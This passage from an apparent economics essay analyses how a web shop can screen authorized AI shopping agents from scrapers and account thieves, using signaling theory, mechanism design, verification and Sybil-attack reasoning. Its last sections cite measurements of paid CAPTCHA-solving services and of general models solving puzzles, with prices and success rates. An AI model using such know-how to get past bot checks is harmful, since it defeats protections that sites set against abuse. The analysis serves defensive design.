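Suppose the shop blocks everyone, so every operator gets nothing, and one agent passes a challenge that costs five cents. A scraper would lose four cents even if the shop let it in, so the shop can rule out scrapers. It should conclude that the agent is authorized and admit it. The shoe buyer would then gain 45 cents by passing the challenge, so the two types would no longer pool.

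The same reasoning doesn't apply if the adversary is the account thief. The thief would gain $1.95 from admission, so the shop can't rule it out and may go on believing that any agent that passes is a thief. The shoe buyer can't use passing to show that it's authorized, because a thief would pass too. Mittal uses the intuitive criterion to favor separation over pooling, but only where passing costs the impostor more than it gains.

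No challenge, however hard, can identify the shoe buyer, because a thief with the same costs gives up only at a higher difficulty. This differs from Spence's job market, where an abler worker can always prove their ability with enough education, because the less able worker gives up first.

A pool on admission also withstands the criterion, for a simpler reason. An agent that the shop already admits gains nothing by proving it is authorized, unless the shop offers better treatment in return, such as a higher request limit. In Spence's model, by contrast, a worker who proves high ability earns a higher wage.

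Pooling can persist even when everyone solves a pointless puzzle. Both types would like to skip the puzzle and still get in, so the shop can't rule out the adversary when an agent skips it. The threat of being blocked keeps everyone solving it. In *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course, however, Wolitzky (2024) points out a weakness in such pools. If the receiver has to spend even a little to observe the signal, it won't bother when everybody sends the same one. The less desirable type then stops sending it. The stable outcome is semi-separating, with just enough of that type cheating to make checking worthwhile. For a shop that spends resources on verifying puzzle answers, this would mean that a small number of junk answers keep coming from adversaries.

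### Riley's least-cost separation, and doubts about it

Where the intuitive criterion does rule out pooling, it leads to a particular separating equilibrium. The least desirable type sends no signal, and each higher type sends the smallest signal that the type just below it wouldn't copy. Wolitzky credits this least-cost separating equilibrium to Riley. For example, suppose workers have abilities 1, 2 and 3, their wage equals their perceived ability, and each unit of education costs them 1 divided by their ability. The least able get no education. Those of ability 2 get one unit, since copying them would cost the least able 1 and raise their wage by 1. Those of ability 3 need three units, since the two extra units would cost workers of ability 2 half each and raise their wage by 1.

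Riley (1979) reached this outcome differently in *Informational Equilibrium*. He studied competing buyers and showed that no ordinary Nash equilibrium exists when there is a continuous range of qualities. Kreps and Sobel explain that a buyer can often disrupt separation with one offer that attracts several types and is still profitable. Riley therefore asked whether such an offer would remain profitable after other buyers reacted to it.

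For example, an online shop might drop its challenge to attract agents that dislike puzzles. A rival would then draw the authorized agents away with a challenge that takes them little effort and slightly better terms, leaving the first shop with the thieves. If the first shop foresees this, it keeps its challenge. The argument assumes that agents compare shops and switch easily, which seems plausible for buying running shoes but less so for choosing a bank or an email account.

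A stricter test called D1, which Wolitzky attributes to Banks and Sobel, compares the chance of admission each type would need before attempting the challenge. A scraper facing the $0.002 challenge would need at least a 20 percent chance, while the shoe buyer, paying five cents, would need only 10 percent. Any chance high enough for the scraper is therefore more than enough for the shoe buyer, so under D1 the shop should attribute an unexpected pass to the shoe buyer. This rules out the pool on blocking, even though passing can be profitable for the scraper, and leaves the semi-separating outcome. If the adversary is instead a thief with the same five-cent cost as the shoe buyer, the thief needs only a 2.5 percent chance, so the shop should attribute the pass to the thief, and the pool on blocking remains.

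Other work supports Riley's outcome in a standard, well-behaved class of games. In *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, Eső and Schummer (2008) consider unexpected signals that the receiver could attribute unambiguously to one set of types. They show that only Riley's equilibrium is immune to such signals in these games.

Still, these tests can select an equilibrium that makes everybody worse off. Suppose 90 percent of workers have ability 2 and the rest have ability 1. With no education, everyone earns the average of 1.9. An abler worker could get slightly more than 0.1 units of education, which the less able wouldn't copy even for a wage of 2, and net about 1.95. The intuitive criterion therefore rules out this pooling equilibrium. But in the least-cost separating equilibrium, abler workers need a full unit of education and net only 1.5, while the less able get 1.

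Kreps and Sobel report the objection that the criterion measures gains against the payoffs of an equilibrium it then rejects. Wolitzky raises another, the "Stiglitz critique", which is that the reasoning depends on an imagined speech in which the sender explains why the receiver should believe it, and if senders can make such speeches, the model should include them. An automated filter at a shop may not reason about unexpected behavior at all. A shop that wanted to test its beliefs could instead admit a small random sample of passing agents and see what they do.

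### Skill at passing muddles the result

Most of these arguments assume that one hidden trait determines both an operator's costs and its value to the service. But *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes a test for cases where a sender's cost and its value to the receiver are only imperfectly correlated, partly to avoid selecting separation where it makes no sense. Web agents are probably such a case, because an operator can be good at passing challenges for reasons that have little to do with its purpose.

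In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik give each person two hidden traits. The "natural action" is what the person would do if nobody were judging. "Gaming ability" is how easily the person can raise the action above that level. An observer sees only the action and wants to infer the natural one. For instance, a website may rank highly because it is relevant to the search or because its owner is good at search engine optimization. Frankel and Kartik show that as the rewards for a high action grow, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

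The linear version in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) makes this easy to see. The observed action is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is how strongly the decision responds to x, and m is how easily people can manipulate x. If m is 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated and vary equally, x accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in η. That is 80 percent when β is 0.5, 50 percent when β is 1, and 20 percent when β is 2.

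The same effect can occur at the shop. Suppose the shop scores how closely an agent's browsing resembles an ordinary customer's. All 600 authorized agents score well without trying. Of the 400 adversarial operators, 40 can fake a good score for 10 cents, 120 for $1, and 240 for $5. If the shop admits every agent with a good score, how well a good score identifies authorized agents depends on how much admission is worth to the adversarial operators.

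| Value of a good score to an adversary | Adversaries who fake it | Authorized share of good scores |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0 | 100% |
| $0.50 | 40 | 94% |
| $2.00 | 160 | 79% |

In the last row, the authorized share has fallen below the 80 percent threshold because the reward has grown, while the test and the agents have stayed the same. If a shop introduces a score to protect its product pages and later uses it to protect stored payment cards, the score may no longer be as accurate.

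*Muddled Information* also finds that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the existing observers less well informed. If a good score is worth $0.50 to an adversary at one shop, it becomes worth $2.00 when three similar shops start accepting it. The share of good scores at the original shop that belong to authorized agents then falls from 94 percent to 79 percent, even though that shop has changed nothing. Any credential that many sites accept carries this risk unless its cost to adversaries grows with its use.

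The result differs sharply from Frankel and Kartik's later work on how wasteful signaling is, where people differ along a single dimension and still separate when the stakes rise. With two hidden traits and one observed action x, the single-crossing condition fails. Someone with a high natural action and someone with high gaming ability can choose the same x.

Their remedy is to respond less strongly to the data than it seems to justify. In one illustration, a decision-maker starts with β = 1, finds that people have begun to manipulate x, and keeps adjusting the rule until it fits the behavior it produces, which happens at β = 0.7. Committing to β = 0.6 would give more accurate decisions because people would manipulate less. That commitment is hard to keep, since the less manipulated data would then justify β = 0.75. A shop would likewise be tempted to open more valuable functions to agents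 with good scores as soon as those agents appeared trustworthy.

### When separation costs more than it saves

Suppose 95 percent of requests are authorized and the shop admits everyone. On average, it gains $0.95 per request from authorized agents and loses $0.20 to adversarial ones, which leaves $0.75. A challenge that separated the types perfectly would save the $0.20, but every authorized agent would bear c_A. The challenge therefore wastes more than it saves if 0.95 × c_A exceeds $0.20, or c_A exceeds about $0.21. This comparison counts c_A together with the shop's losses and assumes that c_A is effort or delay rather than a payment that the shop keeps. It leaves out the adversary's gain from admission, which would favor pooling further.

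| Authorized share | Loss per request if the shop admits everyone | Highest worthwhile cost per authorized agent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 95% | $0.20 | $0.21 |
| 90% | $0.40 | $0.44 |
| 80% | $0.80 | $1.00 |

Below 80 percent, the shop would block everyone if it couldn't separate the two types. Separation is always better than that, because authorized agents pass only if admission is worth it to them, and the shop gains from each one it admits.

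In Riley's outcome, the burden of separation doesn't fall as adversaries become rarer, which Kreps and Sobel consider its least appealing feature. If one car in a hundred is a lemon, owners of good cars must offer the same long warranties as if half were, but if there are no lemons, they don't need to offer them. Kreps and Sobel think it more reasonable for the burden on good types to shrink with the share of bad ones, as it does in a pool. They describe an alternative by Mailath and colleagues in which the receiver, where possible, treats an unexpected signal as an attempt to move to another equilibrium that some types prefer. In their setting, this approach selects pooling.

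If the account thief pays five times as much as the shoe buyer to pass the challenge, keeping the thief out costs the shoe buyer at least 40 cents, however many thieves there are. That expense is worthwhile if 90 percent of requests are authorized but wasteful at 95 percent.

Frankel and Kartik make a similar comparison for a labor market in which firms invest more productively when they know who they are hiring. Separation is better than pooling if workers' abilities vary widely enough or if abler workers' advantage in signaling grows quickly enough with ability. At the shop, a larger D has much the same effect as a wider spread of abilities, because it makes each mistaken admission more harmful.

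The shop may choose a wasteful challenge because it doesn't bear the authorized agents' costs. If 95 percent of requests come from authorized agents and each pass costs 40 cents, challenging 1,000 requests costs those agents' operators $380 and saves the shop only $200, but the shop still prefers the challenge. It has reason to reconsider only when agents leave. If more than 200 of the 950 authorized agents give up at the challenge, the shop earns less than the $750 it would have made by admitting everyone.

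## How should a service design the challenge when it can choose the cost, the reward and the checks?

In the examples so far, the shop has set one challenge and decided only whether to admit the agents that pass. A real service can also offer several kinds of access, attach a different burden to each, and check some of what agents claim. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding the best rules when participants know something the designer doesn't and choose whatever suits them. It usually assumes that the designer can commit to the rules, which here means the shop can't tighten them after seeing who passed.

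The rules must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires each type of agent, authorized or adversarial, to prefer the treatment intended for it to the treatment intended for the other type. The participation constraint requires authorized agents to do at least as well by taking part as by leaving. It doesn't apply to adversarial agents, because the service benefits when they leave.

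### A slow lane and a fast lane

Suppose the shop offers slow access for free and fast access behind a challenge. Delay takes away much of the value for the shoe buyer, whose user is waiting, and little for the scraper. With invented figures:

| | Shoe buyer | Scraper |
|---|---|---|
| Slow access, free | 30 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Fast access, before the cost of the challenge | 50 cents | 1.0 cents |
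| Fast access, after a half-cent challenge | 49.5 cents | 0.5 cents |

The shoe buyer takes the fast lane and the scraper takes the slow one. Without a slow lane, the scraper would pass a half-cent challenge, because a page is worth one cent to it. With a slow lane, passing only upgrades the scraper to the fast lane, which is worth 0.2 cents to it. The basic condition for separation still holds, but it now applies to the value of the upgrade. Any challenge that costs each agent more than 0.2 cents and at most 20 cents will separate them.

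The drawback of this arrangement is that the shop now serves scrapers, though slowly. The lowest challenge cost that works falls from just over 1 cent to just over 0.2 cents, which saves 900 authorized agents about $7.20 in total. With 100 scrapers, that saving alone justifies the slow lane only if serving each scraper costs the shop less than 7.2 cents. The slow lane also helps authorized agents that fail the challenge by mistake, because they keep access worth 30 cents instead of getting none.

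The menu makes the account thief harder to screen out. A slow login is almost as useful to a thief as a fast one, so the free lane would have to allow only browsing. If browsing alone is worth 10 cents to the shoe buyer and nothing to the thief, logging in is worth another 40 cents to the shoe buyer and still $2.00 to the thief. The challenge must then cost the thief more than five times as much as it costs the shoe buyer, up from four times without the free lane.

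### What an insurance menu can and can't do

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyzes the best-known menu of this kind. In the model, customers dislike risk and differ only in how likely they are to have an accident, which they know and insurers don't. Each policy fixes both a price and an amount of cover, so customers can't buy as much cover as they like at a given rate.

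"Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets" proves that a single policy for everyone can't survive competition. Such a policy would break even by making money on low-risk customers and losing it on high-risk ones. But low-risk customers are more willing than high-risk ones to give up some cover for a lower premium. A rival could therefore offer slightly less cover at a better rate, attract only the low-risk customers, and leave the first insurer with the high-risk ones, who lose it money. The only possible equilibrium is a pair of policies. High-risk customers buy full cover at a rate that reflects their risk, while low-risk customers get a better rate but so little cover that high-risk customers don't want it.

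The limit on cover can be severe. Suppose everyone has $100,000 and would lose $84,000 in an accident, which has a probability of 50 percent for high-risk customers and 20 percent for low-risk customers. Suppose also that people value wealth by its square root. High-risk customers then insure the whole loss for $42,000. Low-risk customers can insure only about $16,400 of it, because high-risk customers would switch to the low-risk policy if it covered more. Only the low-risk customers lose from this separation, and the high-risk customers gain nothing from it.

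If high-risk customers are rare, even this pair may not last, because a single offer for both high-risk and low-risk customers can draw them away from it. Riley later tried to solve this problem by letting rivals react.

The shop can usefully limit how many pages an agent reads, as well as charging for access. An agent buying shoes may need only 20 pages, so a limit of 20 per visit wouldn't affect it, while a scraper that came for 5,000 would miss nearly all of them. Limiting quantity is harder in insurance because low-risk customers also want full cover.

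Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that an insurer may do better by losing money on the high-risk policy and recovering it on the low-risk one, which can leave both groups of customers better off. The shop could similarly give scrapers a free file of product prices. If that raised the value of the slow lane to a scraper from 0.8 to 0.95 cents, the cost of the fast lane's challenge could fall to just over 0.05 cents. The shop has no comparable offer for thieves, because it wouldn't want to give them anything they would accept in place of stolen accounts.

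### Burdens that destroy value

An operator deciding whether to continue cares only about the total cost, so a puzzle that costs five cents to solve deters it as much as a five-cent fee. If 900 authorized agents each solve the puzzle, $45 is lost to effort or delay. A fee would instead give the shop that $45, which it could return through lower prices.

Economists have nonetheless found uses for pure waste. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) consider a government that wants to help people with low earning ability but can observe only their income. A more able person could work less and pose as an intended recipient. They show that the government should make recipients earn slightly less than they would choose to. This small reduction barely matters to the intended recipients, but it hurts impostors much more because they are already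 earning far less than they would like. The government can then pay a larger benefit without attracting impostors.

In their numerical example, one person earns 1 per unit of effort and the other earns 2. Without the restriction, the government can transfer at most 1.25. Holding the recipient's earnings to 3.6 allows a transfer of 1.575, and the recipient's utility rises from 3.454 to 3.500 despite the restriction. The result depends on knowing roughly what each group prefers.

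A shop can use the same reasoning when it restricts what an admitted agent can do. For example, it could let agents send orders only to addresses the customer has used before. Most shoe buyers would lose little, but a thief who wanted the shoes sent elsewhere would lose most of the value of the account.

Nichols and Zeckhauser call a burden that produces nothing an "ordeal". If a benefit is worth 100 units to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal with a burden of 11 units deters only the second, and the first still gains 89. They conclude that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, but this ordeal burdens both applicants equally. Like the five-cent challenge against the scraper, it works because the intended recipient values the benefit more, so it would fail against the thief.

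The paper also states the limits of its two-person example. With many kinds of people, any practical set of restrictions will miss some impostors and turn away some of the people it was meant to help.

### When a free lottery is better

In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008), Hartline and Roughgarden ask when such waste is worthwhile in a system with too few places for everyone. Their motivating examples are networks that delay traffic or demand computation from senders. They seek to maximize the total value of the places to those who get them, minus the burdens that everyone bears.

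Suppose two agents want one place and value it at v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is larger. In an auction where agents compete by wasting effort, the first agent wins after wasting effort equivalent to v₂, so the net benefit is v₁ − v₂. A lottery wastes no effort and gives an average benefit of (v₁ + v₂)/2, which is better whenever v₁ is less than three times v₂.

For larger groups, whether a burden does better than a lottery depends on how widely values vary. If there are many more agents than places and values are spread evenly between zero and $1, a lottery yields an average of 50 cents per place. A 50-cent burden would restrict the places to agents that value them at 75 cents on average, but would leave those agents a net gain of only 25 cents each. If instead nine agents in ten value a place at 10 cents and the tenth values it at $10, a lottery yields an average of $1.09 per place, while an 11-cent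 burden yields $9.89.

Hartline and Roughgarden prove the general version for agents whose values come independently from the same known distribution. The optimal rule depends on the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a value lies just above some level, given that it is at least that high. A lottery with no burden is optimal if the hazard rate never falls as values rise, and an auction in which agents bid burdens is optimal if it never rises. If the hazard rate rises over some values and falls over others, the optimal rule combines the two.

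They also compare burdens with real payments, which can achieve the full value because nothing is wasted. With n agents and k places, burdens can always secure a share of that value that shrinks only with the logarithm of n/k, while a lottery guarantees only k/n. They call the loss from using burdens instead of payments relatively modest. It still seems large in absolute terms, because with 1,024 agents and one place, the simple rule in their proof guarantees 1/22 of the full value, though a lottery guarantees only 1/1,024.

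These results don't cover adversaries. They count every agent's gain as a benefit, which makes sense for sharing scarce capacity among authorized agents but not for keeping thieves out. An auction in which agents bid by accepting burdens would give the places to whoever values them most, and at the login page that is the thief. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows how much each agent loses per unit of burden. Hartline and Roughgarden point out that a network may not know this and that the problem then becomes far harder. A shop faces this harder problem when it can't tell whether an agent is solving the puzzle itself or buying the answer.

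### Claims that only some agents can make

A service can try to make a false claim impossible instead of burdensome. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies settings where the messages someone can send depend on what is true of them. For example, a person with only $10 in their pocket can't put $20 on the table. If only authorized agents can present some piece of evidence, and presenting it is free, a service can separate the types without burdening anyone.

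The shop should choose carefully which evidence to ask for, as Green and Laffont's main example shows. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restates the example in abstract terms, which can be applied to the shop. Suppose the shop wants to admit agents of new and established customers but not strangers. A new customer would naturally offer a confirmed email address as proof, but a stranger can obtain one too. Both new and established customers can show a paid order, which a stranger can't. If the shop asks each group for its most natural proof, strangers get in by posing as new customers. The shop can admit both groups of customers and keep strangers out by asking everyone for a paid order.

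Under the second rule, a new customer in effect passes as an established one. This makes a standard result, the revelation principle, fail. Under that principle, anything a designer can achieve can also be achieved with rules that make it best for everyone to report their type truthfully. Green and Laffont showed that the principle still holds if the possible claims are nested, meaning that if a stranger can pass as a new customer and a new customer can pass as an established one, the stranger can also pass as an established one. Strausz makes the principle hold in general by separating the claim from the proof. An agent can truthfully say that it acts for a new customer, and the shop decides which document it must show.

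*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) gives a test for rules of this kind. A rule passes if, for every false claim, either the agent wouldn't want to make it or the designer can detect or prevent it. The shop therefore needs to impose a burden only for the claims it can't check.

### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Checking takes staff time or computation, so a service has to decide which claims deserve it. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study how a designer should allocate one item among several agents who all want it, when the designer can't charge for it. Each agent knows how much the designer would gain by choosing that agent. The designer can pay to learn this about any agent without error.

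The best rules provably favor one agent. Suppose the shop has one place in an early sale and wants to give it to the agent that would bring the most business. A check costs $5, and the shop sets a threshold of $3 after that cost, so the cutoff for claims is $8. If no other agent claims to be worth more than $8, the favored agent gets the place unchecked. Otherwise, the shop checks whichever agent made the highest claim and awards the place only if the claim is true. The other agents can't gain by exaggerating, because they never win without a check. The favored agent can't either, because its own claim doesn't affect whether it gets the place unchecked.

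Low claims go unchecked because checking them would cost the service more than it could gain. A shop that admits thousands of agents faces a different problem from a service that awards a single place, but the same reasoning supports giving unverified agents harmless default access and checking those that ask to use stored cards or place bulk orders.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) similarly limits checks on people or agents who report their own skill. The designer verifies only some reports and accepts some bias in the resulting grades. If the designer knows how skill varies, it can cap either the bias or the amount of verification.

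The more a caught impostor loses, the fewer agents the shop has to check. Suppose a thief spends five cents on getting in, gains $2.00 if it isn't caught, and faces no penalty except exclusion if it is. If the shop catches it with probability q, its expected profit is (1 − q) × $2.00 − $0.05, so the shop has to catch more than 97.5 percent of thieves to deter them. If each caught thief also lost $38, catching one in 20 would be enough.

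If penalties are unlimited, a check that works only sometimes is nearly as good as a perfect one. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) make this point in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, about earlier work by Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues in *Mechanism Design*. In Ball and Kattwinkel's own applications, the agent can walk away at any time, so the worst it faces is exclusion. The same is usually true online, unless the service already holds something of the operator's, such as a deposit.

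Limits on penalties also change the best rule. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies how to award a prize when false claims are discovered only afterward. When there are many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Because claimants below the threshold can still win, they gain less by exaggerating.

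Burdens and checks can also work together. In *Costly Verification and Money Burning*, Patel and Urgun (2024) let the designer use either or both when awarding one item. If the best rule distinguishes all the claimants, those with low claims face only a burden, which grows with the claim until the item is worth as much as a check costs. Above that level, the chance of a check rises and the burden stays the same, because without it people with little to lose from a failed check would submit high claims. In other cases, the best rule uses only checks and treats many claimants with low claims alike.

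They assume that the burden hurts the designer too, as when the time a manager spends on paperwork is lost to the company. If it hurt only the claimants, they note, the designer would have no reason to use checks. This may help explain why a website would choose a puzzle over an investigation, since a puzzle mostly burdens visitors, while the site has to pay for an investigation.

### When the test makes mistakes

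Real tests reject some authorized agents and pass some adversarial ones. Let e be the cost of one attempt and π its chance of success, with the same subscripts as before. An authorized agent finds an attempt worthwhile if e_A ≤ π_A × v_A, and an adversarial one stays away if e_M > π_M × v_M. False rejections therefore lower the highest cost that authorized agents will accept, and false passes raise the cost needed to deter adversarial ones.

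If the service can scale the cost of an attempt up or down for both types, it can find a suitable level only if

(e_M/e_A) × (π_A/π_M) > v_M/v_A.

A test that authorized agents pass more often than adversarial ones can therefore work even without a cost difference. Against the thief, the right-hand side is 4. If an attempt costs both agents the same and the shoe buyer passes 90 percent of the time, the challenge separates them only if the thief passes less than 22.5 percent of the time.

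| Thief's chance of passing | Cost per attempt that separates the types |
|---|---|
| 50% | none |
| 20% | over 40 cents, up to 45 cents |
| 1% | over 2 cents, up to 45 cents |

The last row is the most encouraging result so far for the shop. With a check that stops 99 thieves in 100, an equal burden of slightly over two cents is enough. The shop still needs that burden, because if attempts were free, a thief would gain from trying even with a 1 percent chance of $2.00.

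Even after the thieves leave, the test still rejects some authorized agents. If 900 authorized agents each try once, 90 fail, and the shop loses $2 on each, or $180 in total. It may do better with a more lenient test and a slightly higher burden, or by letting agents that fail use the slow lane.

Errors also narrow the thin margin in the earlier example, where 20 of 100 adversarial agents got through. If the 900 authorized agents pass only 90 percent of the time, the shop's gain falls from $1,800 to $1,620, while its loss stays at $1,600. If attempts are free and each adversarial agent can try three times, about 49 of them get in and the shop loses heavily.

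Ball and Kattwinkel add that anyone can fail a test on purpose, by leaving a question blank or withholding a document, and the designer can't tell this from an honest failure. A service can therefore reward passing but not failing. If it found that account thieves were better at its puzzle than shoe buyers, admitting the agents that fail wouldn't help, because the thieves would then fail on purpose.

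They also give a way to compare tests. Suppose authorized agents pass test X 90 percent of the time and adversarial agents pass it 45 percent of the time. For test Y, the rates are 60 and 40 percent. A service using X could randomly admit two-thirds of the agents that pass. Authorized agents would then get in 60 percent of the time, as with Y, but adversarial agents would get in only 30 percent of the time. X can therefore replace Y whatever the stakes. The comparison here depends on the ratio of the adversarial pass rate to the authorized one, which is one-half for X and two-thirds for Y.

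Better tests don't necessarily benefit authorized agents. Ball and Kattwinkel apply their model to a seller who can partly verify a buyer's market segment. The seller charges more to buyers who value the product more, and as verification approaches perfection, the seller captures the buyers' entire gain. A shop that could identify agents with urgent errands might likewise charge them more for the fast lane.

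### One operator with many identities

All of these rules work only if the service can count its participants. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that each customer buys only one policy, an assumption they themselves call objectionable. Without it, a high-risk customer could buy several of the small, cheap policies meant for low-risk customers. Insurers can prevent this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers.

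If insurers can't see a customer's other policies, the result changes. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko revisit the model and let insurers and customers decide what to disclose. In equilibrium, low-risk and high-risk customers buy the same policy, and high-risk customers add a second one that stays undisclosed, so the insurer selling the shared policy can't tell the two groups apart.

Online, an operator can often open a new account as easily as a customer can buy a second policy. John Douceur's 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack" introduced the name computer scientists use for exploiting a system with many accounts. In the free lottery, an operator with 1,000 accounts competing against 100 single-account agents wins about 91 percent of the places. A slow lane with a limit per account has the same weakness.

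Even rules that reward honesty from every participant can fail if one participant can pose as two. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied this problem in auctions. Suppose two advertising slots are for sale under a rule that charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. A rival bids $10 for the pair, and a company values it at $12. If the company bids honestly, it wins and pays $10. If it instead uses two names and bids $9 for one slot under each, it wins both slots and pays $1 under each name, which is the rival's $10 bid minus the other name's $9 bid.

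The earlier calculation for a credential with a cap on visits also gives the most that a service with accounts can make an adversary pay per request. If a new identity costs F and includes n free requests, an operator who replaces each identity when those run out never pays more than F/n per request. A $1 identity with 500 free requests costs an adversary $0.002 per request, a fifth of what a page is worth to the scraper.

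An authorized agent may use only m of its n requests, so it pays F/m for each. To separate the types, the shop needs

n × v_M < F ≤ m × v_A.

With a quota of 500, the fee must exceed $5 to keep the scraper out, and the shoe buyer will pay that only if it expects to make more than ten requests worth 50 cents each. With a quota of 20, a fee just over 20 cents is enough, and a single request justifies paying it. A quota close to what authorized agents use therefore lets the service charge a much lower fee. No combination of fee and quota keeps the thief out without also deterring authorized agents, because v_M is larger than v_A and m can't be larger than n.

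The formula assumes that a service treats new and old identities the same. The service could instead give new identities less until they have built up a record, but honest newcomers would also get less.

### Which lever to pull first

These results suggest that the shop should start by lowering the adversary's reward. Asking for a card's security code before charging a stored card might cut the value of a hijacked account from $2.00 to 20 cents, while lowering the value of the shoe buyer's visit from 50 to 45 cents. Any challenge that costs both agents more than 20 cents and at most 45 would then separate them, whereas no challenge did before.

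The service can also attach the cost to abuse, so that authorized agents rarely incur it. Suppose each failed login makes the next attempt cost two cents of computation. A customer's agent that has the right password pays nothing. If one stolen password in 200 works, a password tester spends almost $4 for every account it opens, twice what the account is worth to it. A new identity must also cost at least two cents, or the tester will switch to a new one after each failure.

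Passes also have to be hard to transfer. If 50 scrapers can share one pass that costs 10 cents, each pays 0.2 cents, while an agent buying shoes with its own pass pays the full 10. Tying the pass to one session or one key removes that discount, as long as the holder can't relay other agents' requests.

Raising the difficulty comes last because it usually leaves the ratio between authorized and adversarial agents' costs unchanged. It helps only if some level of difficulty would separate the two and the current challenge is below that level.

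## Do puzzles cost adversarial agents more than authorized ones?

Because solver services sell answers to puzzles, the price of an answer caps what an adversarial operator pays to pass. Let s be the price of one bought answer and π the share of bought answers that the site accepts. If solving costs the operator k_M per unit of difficulty d, one pass costs

c_M = min(k_M × d, s/π).

Once k_M × d reaches s/π, making puzzles harder burdens only operators who solve their own, unless it also makes bought answers more expensive or less reliable.

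When an answer costs $0.002, the scraper that values a page at one cent buys the answer and keeps 0.8 cents. The account thief keeps almost all of its $2.00. If the shoe buyer's agent passes too, the puzzle doesn't separate authorized agents from adversarial ones. In a 2010 study of CAPTCHA-solving services, Marti Motoyama and colleagues similarly compared the price of an answer with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

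The price cap mostly helps adversaries. An authorized agent stays within the service's limits, and a service that poses puzzles is likely to forbid bought answers. If it does, the agent's operator has to pay for the model's own attempt or ask the user to solve the puzzle.

### What a bought answer costs

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, measured how well this market works. They put login forms behind four widely used products and bought answers from seven solver services. Two of the products, hCaptcha and version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA, can show image puzzles. Cloudflare's Turnstile mainly checks the browser in the background, and version 3 of reCAPTCHA gives each session a score between 0 and 1 without ever showing a puzzle. The researchers ran 100 completed trials for each service on each form it claimed to support, and checked every answer with the product's own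 verification system.

| Challenge | Services that offer it | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 of 7 | 100% | 53 seconds |
| Turnstile, managed | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 seconds |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 of 7 | 100% | 17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58–100% | 93 seconds |
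| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63% (average 23%) | 18 seconds |

The services charged $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 answers, or 0.01 to 0.5 cents each. At those prices, a puzzle they reliably answer can't deter an operator who values admission at a cent.

The harder version of hCaptcha barely raises an adversary's cost. One of the two services that sell answers to it succeeded only 58 percent of the time, but the other succeeded every time and charges at most $2.10 per 1,000 answers. An adversary that uses the better service pays about a fifth of a cent per answer for either version.

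Two services returned answers for reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile in 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests they use software. Several others took 40 to 90 seconds, which would fit human workers or real browsers. The buyer sees the same interface either way. Ousat and colleagues report that in 2023 Jin and colleagues found that AI solvers rivaled human workers and that services adapted as new kinds of challenge appeared.

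They also cite an analysis of 22 groups that test stolen passwords. The groups used solver services and rented home internet connections in 65 percent of their attacks, and 85 percent of the targets had bot detection. The groups evidently consider these tools worth the money.

### A low success rate can still be cheap

Three of the seven services never obtained a reCAPTCHA v3 score above Google's default threshold of 0.5. The other four succeeded 26, 30, 41 and 63 percent of the time. Ousat and colleagues explain that an answer produced on a solver's own systems carries little of the history used to calculate the score. These results matter because version 3 is the most common of the four products. Ousat and colleagues found at least one product on 35,786 of about 350,000 home pages, and version 3 accounted for 67 percent of those sites.

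But a low success rate doesn't necessarily make successful answers expensive. The most successful service charges $1.80 to $3.00 per 1,000 answers. If it bills for failures too, each success costs 0.29 to 0.48 cents, so the scraper still makes a profit. With the service that succeeds 26 percent of the time, each success costs 0.56 to 1.15 cents, which is close to the scraper's limit. These figures assume that the listed price range applies to version 3 and that the site lets an operator keep trying.

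The second assumption is important because an operator with a 63 percent success rate fails about 0.6 times for every success. If each failure also cost it an internet address or an account worth two cents, a pass would cost about 1.5 cents and the scraper would give up. The penalty for failing would then provide most of the deterrence, and any authorized agent wrongly given a low score would face it too.

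### What it costs to use a general model

An authorized agent that can't buy an answer will probably try the puzzle with the model it already runs on. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models available in 2025 on 378 puzzles of 18 types and estimated the cost per solved puzzle by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best overall, solving 61 percent of the puzzles on the first attempt. Its expected cost per success was less than 10 cents for the types that models handled well, such as picking out an animal. Six types, including adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order and rotating one picture to match another, cost ten to a hundred times as much. The models averaged less than 20 percent accuracy on each of those six.

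Wang and colleagues consider a puzzle type broken once the models' average success rate exceeds 40 percent. A rate that low can be enough because many sites allow several attempts. A solver with a 40 percent chance on each attempt has about a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of passing within three.

For the shop, even the easy types of puzzle cost authorized agents more than adversarial ones. If the shoe buyer's agent spends five cents on a puzzle and the scraper buys the answer for 0.2 cents, the authorized agent pays 25 times as much.

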